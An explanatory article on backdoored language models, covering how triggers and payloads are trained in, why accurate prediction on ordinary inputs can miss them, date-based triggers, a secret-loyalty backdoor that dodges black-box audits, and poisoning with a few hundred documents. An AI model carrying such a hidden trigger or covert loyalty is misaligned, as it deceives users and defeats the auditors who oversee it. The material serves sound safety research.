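# Backdoored language models that match a clean model on ordinary inputs

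## Next-token prediction, triggers and backdoors

A backdoored language model is one that someone has altered to behave normally on nearly every input but do something else, chosen in advance, when the text contains a feature unknown to the people who test, buy or talk to the model. Computer security researchers study such models mainly as a risk to the many users who download a model or pay another firm to train one. Backdoored models are also relevant to the question of how much someone has learned about a system once they can predict what it will do. The details of prediction matter as much to that question as the details of the attack.

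### Predicting a language model

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers fix the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. To write a sentence or a chatbot's reply, a program repeatedly draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model on the longer text.

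A list of a language model's next-token probabilities after every possible text would describe its behaviour completely. No one could compile that list, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. Anyone who claims to predict a model's behaviour can therefore have checked the claim only on a sample of texts.

A predictor is any method, human or machine, for estimating in advance the probabilities a model will give to the next token. Training pushes the model itself to give high probability to the token a human author actually wrote. A predictor instead tries to match the model's probabilities, including its errors. If the model gives a 20% chance to a wrong answer for the capital of Peru, a good predictor also gives that answer 20%.

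Engineers already use one model to predict another to save time. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) formally describes this method, called speculative decoding. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large target model checks them in parallel and keeps those before the first rejection. The better the draft model predicts the target model, the more tokens are kept per check.

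People are unlikely to match a model's next-token probabilities unaided. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web and collected 18,530 guesses. The participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters, small even then, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, stayed between 26% and 32%. The participants weren't asked to match a model's probabilities, but matching thousands of probabilities can hardly be easier than naming one token. The predictor is therefore better thought of as a machine, or a person using one.

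### Scoring the prediction

The percentages in that game are top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the predictor's favourite token is the one that comes. The measure is easy to collect and ignores everything below first place. Log loss uses the whole distribution. If the predictor gave probability q(x) to the token x that then appeared, its loss on that token is −ln q(x), which is zero for a certainty that comes true and grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero. Write p(x | c) for the model's probability of token x after the text c, and q(x | c) for the predictor's. When the model supplies the tokens, the predictor's expected log loss after c is

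$$L(q \mid c) = -\sum_x p(x \mid c)\,\ln q(x \mid c).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the text is "The capital of Peru is" and the vocabulary has just three tokens.

| Next token | Model's probability p | Predictor's probability q | Predictor's loss if the token comes, −ln q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Quito | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| Cusco | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.609 |

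The predictor's expected loss is 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.887 nats. Even a perfect predictor would not get this down to zero, because the model itself draws its token at random. Someone who stated 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 exactly would still lose 0.802 nats on average. The fair measure of the predictor's ignorance is the difference, 0.085 nats, and this difference is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from the model's distribution to the predictor's:

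$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\,\ln \frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the Peru example, both rank Lima first, so the predictor has the best possible top-1 accuracy, but the KL divergence is above zero because the predictor's probabilities are off. The KL divergence also depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping p and q in this example gives 0.092.

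Nobody knows the true distribution of human text, so researchers can only compare one predictor's loss with another's. Shlegeris and colleagues did this in a second experiment, where they asked people how likely one candidate token was relative to another and used the answers to estimate how much higher human log loss was than GPT-2's. When the target is a language model, anyone who can read its output probabilities can compute the divergence directly, as developers of draft models routinely do. *AngelSpec* (2026) uses the average KL divergence between target and draft as its baseline training loss, but it treats this as a proxy and also trains on total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, 0.2 in the Peru example), which is directly related to how many draft tokens the target accepts.

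A single score for a predictor is an average of such divergences over many chosen texts c. These texts normally come from the model's ordinary inputs, meaning the material on which people test or use it.

### A backdoor in a geography quiz

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a backdoor small enough to follow from start to finish. Khilar fine-tunes a small open model (trains it further on a narrow set of examples) to answer questions about capital cities. Some questions include a wrong guess, such as that the capital of Peru is probably Quito, and the model learns to answer Lima anyway. The backdoor comes from poisoning one in eight training examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changing the answer to agree with the user's guess. The resulting model corrects the user's mistake when the question appears alone but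 endorses it when "Quartz ledger:" comes first.

The phrase is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on, here agreement with a wrong guess, is the payload. The clean model used for comparison lacks the planted behaviour. Khilar made clean models by fine-tuning on the same questions with only honest answers. Khilar also trained the backdoored model on decoys, phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but come with honest answers, so that it would not learn to agree after any odd opening. A trigger can be a topic, a style of writing or some other condition the model can recognise in its input, instead of a fixed string.

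Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1.00 in Khilar's working backdoors. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the backdoored model answers correctly, which is about 0.88 here, the same as without the backdoor. An attacker needs both to be high, because an owner would notice if the model became bad at its job. Khilar built these models to recover the trigger from the change in their weights without running them, but the quiz also shows what a tester sees from outside.

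Khilar measured both numbers on 96 prompts, so they are less precise than two decimal places suggest. A perfect score on 96 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, and the margin of error on an accuracy of 0.88 is six or seven percentage points either way. Clean accuracy also measures correctness rather than agreement with the clean model. Two models that each answer 88% of the questions correctly could fail on different questions and therefore give different answers to 24% of them. Testing whether a backdoored model matches a clean one requires comparing their outputs on each input, and KL divergence is the natural measure for this.

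### From traffic signs to text

The idea of a backdoor comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to classify American traffic signs, but to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The network's average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for one trained on clean data, and it misread 90.3% of the marked stop signs. Text was harder to poison, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, because words are discrete and an altered sentence should keep its meaning for the attack to go unnoticed. Researchers nevertheless applied the method to sentiment analysis, translation and question answering. A typical early example, used as an illustration in *Backdoor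 Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), is a classifier that labels any review containing the letters "tq" as "negative".

A trigger has to be rare in normal use. Vassilev and colleagues include this in their definition of a trojan, the other common name for a backdoor, because a trigger that often appeared by chance would hurt the model's ordinary performance and make its users suspicious. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image as a trigger, after checking that this corner was dark in every unmodified image. The backdoored network's error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's, and slightly below it for some versions of the attack. They concluded that testing on held-out clean data could not by itself detect the attack.

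*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the payload depends on the trigger by running a clean and a poisoned model on the same inputs, with and without the trigger. It measures how far each combination moves the model towards the attacker's chosen label, in logits, the raw scores that a model computes before converting them into probabilities. In three attacks on Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, the trigger alone moved the clean model by 0.3 to 0.7, and the poisoned weights alone accounted for 0.0 to 2.9. Trigger and poisoned weights together produced a shift of 15 to 27, at least 86.6% of which arose only from the combination. Logits are logarithmic, so a shift of 15 multiplies the odds of the attacker's label by more than three million, whereas 0.7 about doubles them. The shift of 2.9 multiplies the odds by 18 on inputs that contain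 no trigger. The right label may still be far ahead, in which case accuracy would not reveal the difference, but a predictor that tracked probabilities closely could detect it.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary bugs

Clean models also go wrong on unusual inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified to make a model misclassify it or misbehave. In images, the change can be too small for a person to see. For chatbots, the best-known similar case is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the restrictions on what the model will write. On a broad reading of the definition, every input containing a backdoor trigger is also an adversarial example, because it is a modified input that produces a wrong output.

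Adversarial inputs and backdoors differ in where the weakness comes from and who can use it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas someone plants a backdoor deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues add in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that anyone may be able to exploit a naturally occurring adversarial example, while a backdoor of the kind they construct requires a secret key that only the malicious trainer and the trainer's friends have. Their keys are cryptographic, and no feasible search will find an input that sets the backdoor off. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" lacks this protection, because anyone who guesses or overhears it can use it.

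Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to survive progress against adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat that input specially. A network that has learned to respond to the trigger "Quartz ledger:" uses the same ability it uses to respond to "Peru".

A backdoor also differs from an ordinary bug because someone designs it to escape testing, whereas a bug escapes only by chance. Khilar's model gets roughly one untriggered question in eight wrong, and so do its clean counterparts. Those errors benefit nobody, and a tester who asks enough questions will find them. Errors that affect only unusual inputs are harder to find. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications, then checks it on a random sample of realistic cases. The check gives a sound estimate of the classifier's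 overall accuracy but will miss errors on very rare kinds of application. A dishonest firm can exploit this by building the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, secures approval, and then selling the method to applicants. The bank's sample misses the backdoor because the firm chose a trigger that honest applications would almost never contain.

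The predictor is in the same position as the bank. Its average log loss or KL divergence usually comes from ordinary inputs, the ones on which people normally test and use a model, and these contain the trigger only by chance. Someone who predicts a model's outputs almost perfectly on ordinary inputs may therefore still not know what the model does when the trigger is present.

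## The argument that accurate prediction can miss a backdoor

The case against relying on accurate prediction has four premises:

1. Whether a model is safe depends on what it does on any input someone may give it.
2. A predictor's accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs.
3. A clean model and a backdoored model can agree on that average and still differ on a trigger.
4. The same predictor then gets the same score on both models, so the score cannot show which of the two someone has.

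If all four premises hold, even an excellent score does not establish that a model is safe. The first two contrast a model's worst and average cases. Developers usually train models to do well on average, and the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this can fail to control rare but very harmful events. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that gives good advice on nearly every project but might, for some project description, propose a device that causes large-scale harm. One such proposal among billions would barely change the assistant's average performance.

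The Center similarly warns that a simplified description of a network's internal activity may leave out whatever matters only in rare cases if it is fitted using KL divergence. For example, a feature that tracks how lethal a proposal is could be very informative about the chance of catastrophe but almost useless for modelling typical behaviour.

### What a rare trigger adds to the loss

Let p be the probability that an ordinary prompt contains the trigger. Let K be the extra loss, in nats, that the predictor suffers on such a prompt because the model produces the payload instead of the clean model's reply. If the two models behave identically on all other prompts, the predictor's average losses per prompt are related by

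$$L_{\text{backdoored}} = L_{\text{clean}} + pK.$$

A 20-token payload adds K = 100 nats of loss if the predictor's loss on each token is five nats higher than it would have been on the clean reply. With p = 10^-9, the average loss then rises by 10^-7 nats. The predictor in the Peru example was off by 0.085 nats on a single token, about 850,000 times as much.

Enough data would separate two scores that differ by 10^-7 nats, but the loss also varies from prompt to prompt for ordinary reasons. If its standard deviation is one nat, the average over three billion prompts is uncertain by about 0.00002 nats, some 180 times the effect of the backdoor. Reducing that uncertainty to 10^-7 nats would take 10^14 prompts. A tester would do better to examine the worst-predicted prompts individually, since about three of the three billion would contain the trigger, and these might stand out.

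The calculation assumes that K is finite. If the predictor assigns zero probability to a token in the payload, its loss on that token is infinite, and so is its expected loss on the backdoored model, however small p is. In principle the score would then separate the two models perfectly, but a test without the trigger would still show a finite loss and no difference.

A predictor can also avoid infinite losses while barely raising its loss on ordinary text. Suppose it gives 99% weight to its own probabilities and 1% to a uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Every token then has a probability of at least 0.01/50,000, or 2 × 10^-7, so the loss on any token is at most about 15.4 nats. The mixing adds at most about 0.01 nats per token to the loss on ordinary text. Even for a payload of a thousand tokens, K is then at most about 15,400, and with p = 10^-9 the payload raises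 the average loss per prompt by at most about 0.000015 nats.

### How many prompts it takes to meet the trigger

If each prompt independently has probability p of containing the trigger, the chance that n prompts all lack it is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). When n = 3/p, this is e^(−3), or about 5%, so a tester needs about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a preprint that puts much of the argument into mathematical form, gives figures of 2,996 prompts for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance when p = 0.001. For p = 10^-9, a 95% chance takes about three billion prompts.

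If a trigger appears in one of every billion prompts, a test of a million prompts would miss it 99.9% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes models that receive billions of queries a day, and at that rate users would set off the trigger by accident every day.

Counting also gives a tester very little information about how rare an unseen event is. If none of a million prompts produces the payload, the observed frequency is zero whether the true probability is one in a billion or one in a billion billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls the problem of estimating probabilities too small to measure by random sampling "low probability estimation". According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), naive sampling is already computationally infeasible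 for probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9.

An attacker can make accidental activation much less likely by choosing a rarer trigger. If the trigger is a random string of ten tokens, there are about 10^47 possibilities. A prompt of a thousand random tokens contains 991 overlapping strings of ten, but this reduces the number of prompts needed only by a factor of about a thousand. At a trillion such prompts a second, a tester would need about 10^25 years for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger.

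### A trigger that nobody uses

The obvious objection to the first premise is that a trigger that never occurs does no harm. If only one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, the backdoor seems to cause at most one failure per billion prompts, and engineers ordinarily accept higher failure rates.

This would be right if the trigger appeared only by chance. But an attacker who knows the trigger can type it, hide it in a web page the model will read, or sell it to others, so its frequency in tests is no guide to its frequency in use. Srivastava writes ε for the first frequency and δ for the second, and gives an example without an attacker, in which a self-driving car's test data contain hardly any snow but its owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

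Srivastava then shows how badly a tester can misjudge the risk in use. Let L be the difference in average harm between triggered and untriggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating the risk from m random tests, there is a case in which its expected error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With ε = 10^-9, a million tests, and a trigger that is always present in use and always does the maximum harm, this comes to about 0.25, but the actual error is larger. A tester who has not encountered the trigger has seen the same outputs from both models and must give both the same estimate. Since the true risks are 0 and 1, the safest estimate is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for both models.

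The objection is partly right. If everyone who knew a ten-token trigger has forgotten it, the backdoor is harmless in practice. And if the first premise covered every kind of failure, no model would pass, because clean models also misbehave on some inputs. The premise is most convincing for what the Alignment Research Center calls catastrophic behaviour, meaning behaviour that must never occur. It is less convincing for something like a geography quiz, where it is reasonable to care about average performance.

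### Testers who choose their inputs

The best objection to the second premise is that testers aren't limited to ordinary inputs. They can also measure the predictor's accuracy on odd phrases, foreign scripts, computer code and every trigger in the published literature. This objection holds whenever the testers can guess what sort of trigger to look for.

Srivastava examines the case where the tester can't guess the trigger. Trigger inputs are distributed at random, and any given input has probability ε of being one. The tester may choose each prompt after studying all the earlier replies, but until a prompt hits a trigger, every reply is exactly what the clean model would have given, so the replies don't help the tester find one. For any strategy, the chance of hitting a trigger within m prompts is at most mε.

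The result depends on the strong assumptions that the replies contain no trace of the backdoor and that the placement of the triggers follows no pattern. It also concerns triggers that are, on average, as rare in use as in tests. Triggers become common in use only when someone with inside knowledge, such as an attacker, supplies them.

Companies often employ red teams, people who attack a system to find its faults. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may come across inputs the red team never considered, or may search for harmful ones with more resources than the red team had. A backdoor's maker has an even greater advantage because they can trigger it without searching.

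*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to measure how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, samples from this unsafe version, and reweights the samples to recover the original model's rate. It can estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 from only 500 samples. This helps when random sampling rarely produces a harmful reply to a given prompt, but with a backdoor, the prompts that trigger the harmful reply are themselves rare. A tester who applied the method to "What is the capital of Peru?" would learn the chance of a bad answer to that question, but nothing directly about the same question with "Quartz ledger:" in front of it.

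If a predictor counts as accurate only when it is right about every possible text, the argument does not apply, because an accurate predictor would also predict the payload. However, nobody could confirm that a predictor met this standard, because it can only be tested on a sample of texts.

### Whether the two models can really agree

The third premise is true if even one pair of models agrees on ordinary inputs and differs on a trigger. A few lines of code can create such a pair by wrapping the clean model in a program that prints the payload if the text contains a chosen phrase and otherwise runs the clean model. The program and the clean model then give identical outputs on every text without the phrase.

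Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, build this pattern into their definition of a backdoor. They consider functions that answer 0 or 1 to each input x. Given an original function f, a distribution D of inputs and a trigger x*, the backdoored function f* has to satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

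In words, the functions disagree on at most a share ε of inputs, and the trigger is among them.

A critic can answer that nobody releases a language model with such an obvious rule attached, and that planting a backdoor by training changes the weights, which disturbs other outputs. Zeng and colleagues found that poisoned weights alone sometimes shifted the model's scores on untriggered text, which gives the second point some support. The size of this disturbance in real language models has to be measured.

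A subtler objection to the fourth premise is that a predictor might be an exact copy of the backdoored model. It would then predict the payload perfectly, and whoever held it would, in some sense, have the missing information. But a predictor copied from the clean model would score only pK worse on ordinary inputs, so the owner of either one would see nearly the same score and could not tell from it whether the predictor contained the backdoor.

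Even comparing the two models side by side might not reveal which one is backdoored. Christiano and colleagues note that if an attacker can choose the trigger freely, inserting an undetectable backdoor becomes too easy, because the original and backdoored functions are symmetrical. Someone who found an input on which they differed would still have to work out which function was the original. In their formal game, they therefore draw the trigger at random after the attacker has fixed the original function, but real attackers can choose their own triggers.

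A tester may have other evidence, such as who trained the model. Suppose that, based on this evidence, there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor with p = 10^-9. A million ordinary prompts without a surprise would lower that chance only to 0.999%.

### A trigger that is a future date

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that estimates the current year from whatever it reads, such as the dates on newspaper articles. It behaves exactly as its developers want until its estimate reaches 2032, then does something completely different.

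For tests on today's documents, p is zero, so the backdoor adds nothing to the predictor's loss and no number of prompts will reveal it. In 2032 p rises to nearly one, and the predictor's loss rises by K nats on almost every prompt. Its earlier scores, perhaps near-perfect for years, would have given no sign of this. The objection that a trigger may never occur does not apply here, because no attacker has to deliver this one.

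The date could easily reach every prompt. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found in *Dating the Model* that providers often insert the current date, hidden from the user, into the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's text. They ran nine recent models on standard tests, changing only this date to cover every day of 2024. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to six percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on mathematics problems.

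These models had no known backdoor, and the differences followed no pattern. The median correlation between date and accuracy on the multiple-choice tests was 0.02. A small change in behaviour between dates is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor, though a large and abrupt change would be hard to mistake for such noise.

The experiment also suggests how to catch a simple date trigger. Twenty years contain about 7,300 days, and a tester who can edit the system prompt could try them all. This makes a date much easier to find by search than ten random tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but the provider's server adds the date and users cannot change it, so they had to run their tests on seven successive days.

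Hilton's model is harder to fool because it doesn't rely on a single line. If testers change the dates on old newspaper articles, a capable model could still detect that the president or the news belongs to another year. Hilton suggests randomising such details, hoping that some combination looks convincing. That may work if the model weighs ordinary evidence about the date, but not if the trigger is something no tester can yet produce, such as the factors of a published number too large for today's computers to factor. Hilton makes a similar point about hash functions, which are quick to compute but hard to run backwards, and cryptographers have used this kind of difficulty to prove that searching for a trigger is hopeless.

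### "Can miss" and "usually misses"

The four premises show that an accurate predictor can miss a backdoor, but not that it usually will. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that normal training and evaluation will "by assumption" not turn up the triggers of trojans. This assumption defines the problem worth worrying about, but it may not hold for any particular backdoor.

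Real backdoors could be easier to find than the ideal one. People like triggers they can remember, and two words from a list of 20,000 make only 400 million ordered pairs, which a well-funded tester could try automatically. An attacker who trained without decoys like Khilar's might also leave a model that misbehaves on many inputs close to the trigger.

Small tests can predict some rare failures. Researchers at Anthropic found that the highest risk of a harmful reply among a set of queries grew with the number of queries, following a power law. They could therefore test a few thousand queries and forecast the worst case among millions. Such a forecast requires the risk to rise gradually towards the extreme cases. A backdoor that also responds to phrases close to its trigger might show this rise, but one that responds only to an exact phrase need not, because a prompt one word away from the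 trigger may be no more likely to activate it than an unrelated prompt.

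## How closely trained backdoored models match clean ones

Training a backdoor into a language model changes weights that the model also uses for everything else, so measurement is the only way to tell how much this disturbs its ordinary behaviour.

### Models with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compared the next-token probabilities of backdoored chatbots with those of the original models. The backdoor was a secret loyalty, in which the model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal, and otherwise seems normal. They trained Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open chat model, at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters), with a politician called A as the principal. The model was to encourage users who showed extreme views to act on them if doing so would benefit A. In all other conversations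 it was to remain an ordinary assistant.

This trigger is a condition rather than a fixed string like "Quartz ledger:", so many differently worded conversations can meet it. The payload varies with the conversation too. The training data also contained near misses, in which the model refuses. In some, the user supports A but isn't extreme, and in others, an extreme user supports a different politician. These near misses serve the same purpose as Khilar's decoys in the geography quiz.

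The training also penalised the model for departing from the original's probabilities on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Lamerton and Roger therefore aimed for the close match on ordinary chats, as an attacker who wanted to avoid notice would.

Lamerton and Roger tested the models on new conversations written by a different AI system from those that wrote the training examples. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the replies showed the loyalty. Its labels matched human labels on 45 of 50 conversations. In the other five, it labeled the reply loyal and the human did not, so the activation rates below are probably slightly too high. For the 7B models in the last three rows, Lamerton and Roger mixed ordinary conversations into the loyalty data, reducing it to the share shown.

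| Model | Shows loyalty when the condition is met | Stays normal when the user isn't extreme | Stays normal with another politician | KL divergence from the original (nats per token) | Tokens per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 | 526 |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 | 233 |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 | 250 |
| 7B, no near misses in training | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 0.0052 | 192 |
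| 7B, 12.5% loyalty data | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0206 | 49 |
| 7B, 6.25% loyalty data | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0238 | 42 |
| 7B, 3.125% loyalty data | 55.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0239 | 42 |

Two models can have similar KL divergences on ordinary chats and still behave very differently near the trigger. The model trained without near misses is 0.0052 nats from the original, barely further than the main 7B model at 0.0043. Yet it showed the loyalty in 22% of conversations with users who weren't extreme, against 1.5% for the main model, and in 19% of conversations about other politicians, against none. Lamerton and Roger think the true figure for other politicians is closer to 13%. The average over ordinary chats barely reflects these differences because so few of those chats come close to the trigger. The mistakes of the model trained without near misses were most common with politicians who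 resemble A, which suggests that it had learned loyalty to a type of politician.

### What 0.0043 nats means

The 7B model's divergence of 0.0043 nats per token is about a twentieth of the predictor's error in the Peru example. It can also be read as the rate at which a text provides evidence about which model wrote it.

Suppose a tester has both the original and the backdoored model and receives a text that one of them wrote. For each token, the tester takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities and adds it to a running total. If the original wrote the text, the total moves towards the original by an average of 0.0043 nats per token. If the backdoored model wrote it, the total moves the other way at nearly the same rate, because KL divergence is almost symmetrical for distributions this close. One nat of evidence therefore takes

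$$\frac{1\ \text{nat}}{0.0043\ \text{nats per token}} \approx 230\ \text{tokens}.$$

On average, 230 tokens provide one nat of evidence, which is weak because it multiplies the odds by only e, or about 2.7. The amount of evidence also varies widely between texts. For distributions this close, the variance of the total in nats is about twice its average, so after 230 tokens the evidence would favour the wrong model nearly a quarter of the time. Reducing the error rate to 1% would take about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four pages, provided the difference is spread over many tokens instead of concentrated in a few.

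A tester who can read the suspect model's probabilities needs even less than four pages of text. Two copies of the same model give the same probabilities for the same text, apart from rounding, so a handful of prompts would show that someone had changed the weights. A tester who has only the original model and sees only text from the suspect model could not calculate the ratio, so they would need more than 2,500 tokens.

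The argument's third premise, that a clean and a backdoored model can agree on ordinary inputs, therefore holds only approximately for this pair. A perfect predictor of the original would lose about 0.86 nats on a 200-token reply from the backdoored model, more than eight million times the 10^-7 nats that a rare trigger added in the earlier calculation. With enough data, the predictor's score would distinguish the two models even if the trigger never appeared.

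But the tester would learn only that something had changed. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's outputs, for example when a company teaches a chatbot its house style, and the diluted models suggest that harmless changes can easily be larger than harmful ones. Lamerton and Roger showed each diluted model loyalty examples roughly the same number of times, but added more and more ordinary WildChat conversations. These models ended up about five times as far from the original as the main 7B model, although they showed the loyalty somewhat less often. This is probably because ChatGPT wrote the replies in WildChat, and training on them made Qwen write more like ChatGPT. A tester who treated distance from the original as a sign of danger would be most suspicious of the models trained on the largest amount of harmless data.

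The low figures also come from a favourable case, since Lamerton and Roger measured the divergence on held-out conversations from the same collection they had used for the penalty. It could be larger on computer code or legal documents. Measuring the divergence requires the original model. Anyone who downloads a modified version of a well-known open model can usually get the original too, but a customer who pays a firm to train a model from scratch has nothing to compare it with.

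### Auditors who know part of the secret

Lamerton and Roger next tested whether an auditor could find the loyalty through conversation alone, without looking at the weights. They set five levels of knowledge:

1. The auditor knows that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that models can have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows what sort of user activates the loyalty, but not who the principal is.
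4. The auditor knows the principal, but not what activates the loyalty.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each level they tried five techniques with prewritten prompts. The simplest was to ask the model outright whom it served. Two others started a confession for the model to complete, either in its reply or in what looked like its private notes. Another removed the chat format and had the model continue a sentence about an assistant's secret loyalty. The last let the model write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies per model at each level.

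No technique exposed the loyalty in any model at the three lowest levels. Once the auditor knew the principal, detection rates ranged from 0 to 17%. The highest rate was five out of 30, when the auditor questioned the 7B model directly. For the diluted models, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 attempts.

Zero out of 30 is weak evidence by itself, since it is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. But the three main models had zero in 1,350 replies combined, which is stronger evidence, even though many of those replies came from the same few prompts.

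The failure at level 3 is surprising because those auditors knew what sort of user to look for. However, most of the prewritten prompts were questions about the loyalty rather than imitations of such a user. An auditor who did imitate one would still have had to name the right politician.

Lamerton and Roger warn that models questioned this way also often confess to hidden objectives they were never trained to pursue. Their automated judge flagged 106 replies across the whole study, but a manual check confirmed only 71. They could check the replies because they knew the right answer, which a real auditor would not know.

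They also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model and then scores them. They ran 20 conversations per model and level. Up to level 4, the trained models' scores were largely indistinguishable from the originals'. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the 1.5B model, 50% with the 7B and 40% with the 32B. But they found loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations with the original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty.

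A high rate of bad replies is therefore not enough to show a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit on the 7B model with four other politicians in A's place, and A stood out on three of Petri's four scores. An auditor could run this comparison for every plausible principal and condition, but Lamerton and Roger consider this prohibitively expensive for even a moderately broad list. With 200 principals, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, it would take 200,000 conversations. A large AI company could probably afford that, but making sure that the right pair is on the list is harder.

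The audits may also have failed partly because the backdoor was weak. The diluted models showed the loyalty in 0, 3 and 0 out of 100 of Petri's conversations, but in more than half of the conversations written to test for it. A payload that rarely appears outside conversations like its training data is hard for an auditor to find but also of limited use to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable, but it is an open question whether it would then be as hard to detect.

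### Checking the training data

The most successful check examined the training data instead of the model. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, 100 random training conversations from each diluted mixture and asked it to rate how concerning each was, from 1 to 5. The instructions mentioned neither loyalties nor politicians. In the mixture with 12.5% loyalty data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the loyalty data. At 6.25%, three of five did, and at 3.125%, one of three did.

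These numbers are small, but Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. A random sample of 100 conversations from the most diluted mixture would contain only about three loyalty conversations, so finding one is a reasonable result. A monitor that read the entire dataset would have thousands of chances to find one.

The method works less well if the data look innocent. Conversations in which an assistant encourages extremism are easy to recognise as bad training material, but Lamerton and Roger cite newer techniques that pass on a behaviour through data that seem harmless. The method also requires access to the training data, which most people who download a model don't have.

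### A few hundred documents among billions of words

Loyalty data made up at least 3% of the training conversations in these experiments. An attacker who can only post pages on the public web would control a far smaller share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, examined how small a share is enough to poison a model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

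Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per token, and it rises sharply when text stops making sense. A rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse.

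With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For a 13B model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If all the documents were of similar length, a monitor that sampled 100 at random would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of picking a poisoned one.

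Souly and colleagues trained a version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Without the trigger it kept writing in English, and it usually did so even after phrases that resembled the trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. On standard benchmarks it performed about as well as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

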